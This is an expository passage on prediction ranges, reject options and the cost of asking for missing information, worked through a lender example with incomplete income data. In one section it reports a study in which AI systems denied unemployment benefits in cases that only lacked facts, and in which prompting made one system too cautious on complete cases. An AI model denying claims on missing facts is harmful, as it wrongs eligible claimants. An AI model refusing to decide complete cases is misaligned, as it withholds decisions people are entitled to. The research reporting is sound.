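A model can predict a range instead of a single number. Conformal prediction is a general way to do this. The analyst trains a model on some of the records, uses it to predict the known outcomes in the others, and finds the margin of error that covers 90% of those outcomes. Adding this margin to each side of a new prediction gives a range that should contain the true outcome 90% of the time, provided the new people are like those in the records.

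Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) proved in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* that this guarantee holds for almost any form of imputation, whether the data are MCAR, MAR or MNAR. But it applies only to the average across everyone. If the ranges are right for 95% of the 750 people who state their income and 75% of the 250 who don't, they are right for 90% overall.

Ranges tend to fail more often for people with blanks because their outcomes are harder to predict. In a linear model with normally distributed variables and one value missing, the shortest range that works 90% of the time has a width of

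2 × 1.645 × √(β²v + σ²),

where β is the weight on the missing variable, v is its variance given the observed values, and σ² is the variance of the remaining noise. With nothing missing, the first term under the root disappears. If β²v is three times σ², someone with that blank needs a range twice as wide.

Zaffran and colleagues therefore aim for a stricter guarantee, which requires 90% coverage for every pattern of blanks m:

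P(outcome in range | M = m) ≥ 0.9.

One fairness argument is that a patient whose data went missing through bad luck shouldn't get a less reliable range. Patterns of missing data can also follow social divisions, for example when hospitals in different cities record different things.

Zaffran and colleagues take the records used to set the margin and delete the values that the new person lacks. One version then uses only the records whose blanks exactly match the new person's, so it can run out of records. The other uses all the records, even those with extra blanks, and tends to give wider ranges. They proved that the first version works under MCAR, but the second needs a further assumption. The method is harder to defend under MNAR, because deleting the income of someone who answered doesn't make that person resemble someone who would have withheld it.

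A later paper, *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025), also relies on MCAR for its proofs, although its methods kept their coverage in simulations of all three classes. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2025) fill in the old records, delete the values the new person lacks, and reweight the records to correct for the difference between the two groups. The guarantee holds under any mechanism if the weights are right, but the analyst has to estimate them. The paper also shows that without this correction, even perfect imputation may not be enough under MAR or MNAR.

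*Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't fill in missing values. Its margin depends on which values are missing and on how a set of decision trees sorts the record. The guarantee is exact for patterns of blanks that appear in the records used to set the margin, and approximate for others. In a test on concrete strength, where each value's chance of being missing depended on the value itself, only this method came close to full coverage for every pattern, but its ranges were wider. When the researchers replaced the trees with imputed values plus missingness indicators, coverage across four settings was between 85% and 89%, below the 90% target. The tree-based method did worst for rare patterns. In hospital data, the patterns with coverage below 85% had hardly appeared in the records used to set the margin.

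These methods give a range for an outcome, such as how much of a loan someone will repay, and they need past outcomes to set how wide the range should be. They can't give the same guarantee for a withheld income, because the lender has no record of what people who withheld their incomes earned.

Coverage for a pattern also doesn't protect each person who has it. If the lender predicts "default" for all 140 younger withholders in the MNAR version, it meets an 85% coverage target but is wrong about all 20 who would have repaid.

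### Referring the case to a person

A decision-maker can also decline to decide. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of models that can do this, traces the basic principle to work by Chow published in 1970. If every error costs 1 and declining to decide costs c, then, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out, the model should decline whenever the probability p of a favourable outcome satisfies

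c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c.

With c at 0.2, the model decides only when p is below 20% or above 80%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only if p is known exactly, which is impossible in practice. A lender that estimates p by assuming the data are MAR when they are MNAR may decide cases it should have referred, or refer cases it should have decided.

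Referring a case to a person helps only if that person can learn more. A loan officer who sees an age and an empty income box can't predict the applicant's income any better than the program could. The officer has to contact the applicant or find another source.

Some automated systems decide cases even when they lack a necessary fact. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to write 250 test questions about unemployment benefits, 56% of which left out facts needed for a decision. They gave four AI systems the relevant law and official guidance. On average, the systems correctly declined to decide in only 15% of the incomplete cases. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, denied benefits in 68% of these cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

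Telling the systems to withhold a decision when facts were missing helped them recognise incomplete cases, but could make them too cautious. GPT 5.2 recognised 90% of incomplete cases, up from 30%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. Afane and colleagues got better results with a checklist. One AI agent lists what the law requires, a second marks each requirement as met or unaddressed, and a third reviews the result before the system decides or names the missing facts. The instructions forbid treating a missing fact as evidence for either side. This method was right in 89% of both complete and incomplete cases.

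The researchers created the gaps by removing facts from tidy descriptions, and real claims are messier. Newer models may also defer more often without a checklist. But naming the missing fact has a practical advantage over giving a low confidence score, because the official then knows what to ask.

### When asking pays

Asking costs money, so a lender may prefer to guess. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) gives the standard test, which is that information is worth obtaining if its expected value is greater than its cost. Suppose that a wrong approval costs the lender 100, a wrong refusal costs it 30 in lost business, and a check that reveals the applicant's true income costs 10. If a share p of a group is eligible, the expected cost per person is

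refuse: 30p

approve: 100(1 − p)

check: 10.

Checking is therefore cheapest when p is between 1/3 and 0.9. If the lender couldn't check, it should approve only when p is above 100 ÷ 130, or about 77%. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) describes such a threshold as the probability at which the decision-maker is indifferent between acting and not acting. The expected cost of deciding without a check is highest at this threshold, at about 23, so a check that cost more than that would never save money.

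The table applies these costs to the lender's withholders. The last two rows use the milder withholding rates based on the American records.

| Version | Age group | Eligible | Refuse | Approve | Check | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAR | Younger | 40% | 12 | 60 | 10 | Check |
| MAR | Older | 60% | 18 | 40 | 10 | Check |
| MNAR | Younger | 14% | 4.3 | 85.7 | 10 | Refuse |
| MNAR | Older | 27% | 8.2 | 72.7 | 10 | Refuse |
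| MNAR, milder | Younger | 31% | 9.2 | 69.2 | 10 | Refuse |
| MNAR, milder | Older | 50% | 15 | 50 | 10 | Check |

Under MAR, the lender checks all 250 withholders because the checks cost 2,500, while refusing everyone would cost 4,200. In the original MNAR version, refusing them all costs only 1,500, so a lender minimising its costs refuses all 250 without asking, including the 50 who are eligible. In the milder version, it asks older people for their income and refuses younger ones without asking.

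All this assumes the lender knows p. If it wrongly assumes MAR in the original MNAR version, it estimates p at 50% and 69% and checks everyone. The checks then reveal that only 20% of withholders are eligible, which gives the lender a reason to stop checking. If it stops, it won't notice if withholders change. It could instead keep checking a random tenth of them, which would cost only about 100 more than refusing all 250.

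These figures are relevant to any rule that requires lenders to ask for a missing value before refusing someone because of it. Under MAR, the rule changes nothing because the lender would ask anyway. In the original MNAR version, it costs the lender an extra 1,000 and prevents 50 wrongful refusals, or 20 per refusal prevented. The lender's figure of 30 leaves out the applicant's loss from being refused. If that loss averages more than 20, the rule does more good than harm even by this narrow calculation.

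If such a rule required lenders to ask only when they were unsure, or only when asking was worth the cost, they could still refuse all 250 people in the MNAR version. To protect the eligible ones, the duty to ask has to apply even when the lender is fairly confident. Afane and colleagues similarly regard further fact-finding in benefit claims as a procedural requirement and not just a statistical trade-off. A legal right to correct personal data protects people less, because it usually helps only after the decision and only if they discover that a value was guessed.

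Asking can also be much cheaper than checking everyone. Suppose the lender sends each withholder a message, at a cost of 0.5, saying it will refuse the loan unless they send proof of an income of at least $52,000. Low earners have no reason to reply. In the original MNAR version, the messages cost 125 and checking the 50 eligible people costs 500. The total is 625, less than half the 1,500 cost of refusing everyone. Even if only half of the eligible people reply, the total is 1,125, still below 1,500.

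So a cost-minimising lender refuses without asking only if it has to pay for a full check on everyone. The message does pressure people who withheld their income for privacy, since they must now reveal it or lose the loan. If a lender had promised not to hold silence against anyone, as the consent-protecting rule requires, it could still invite people to answer, but it couldn't threaten to refuse them if they didn't.
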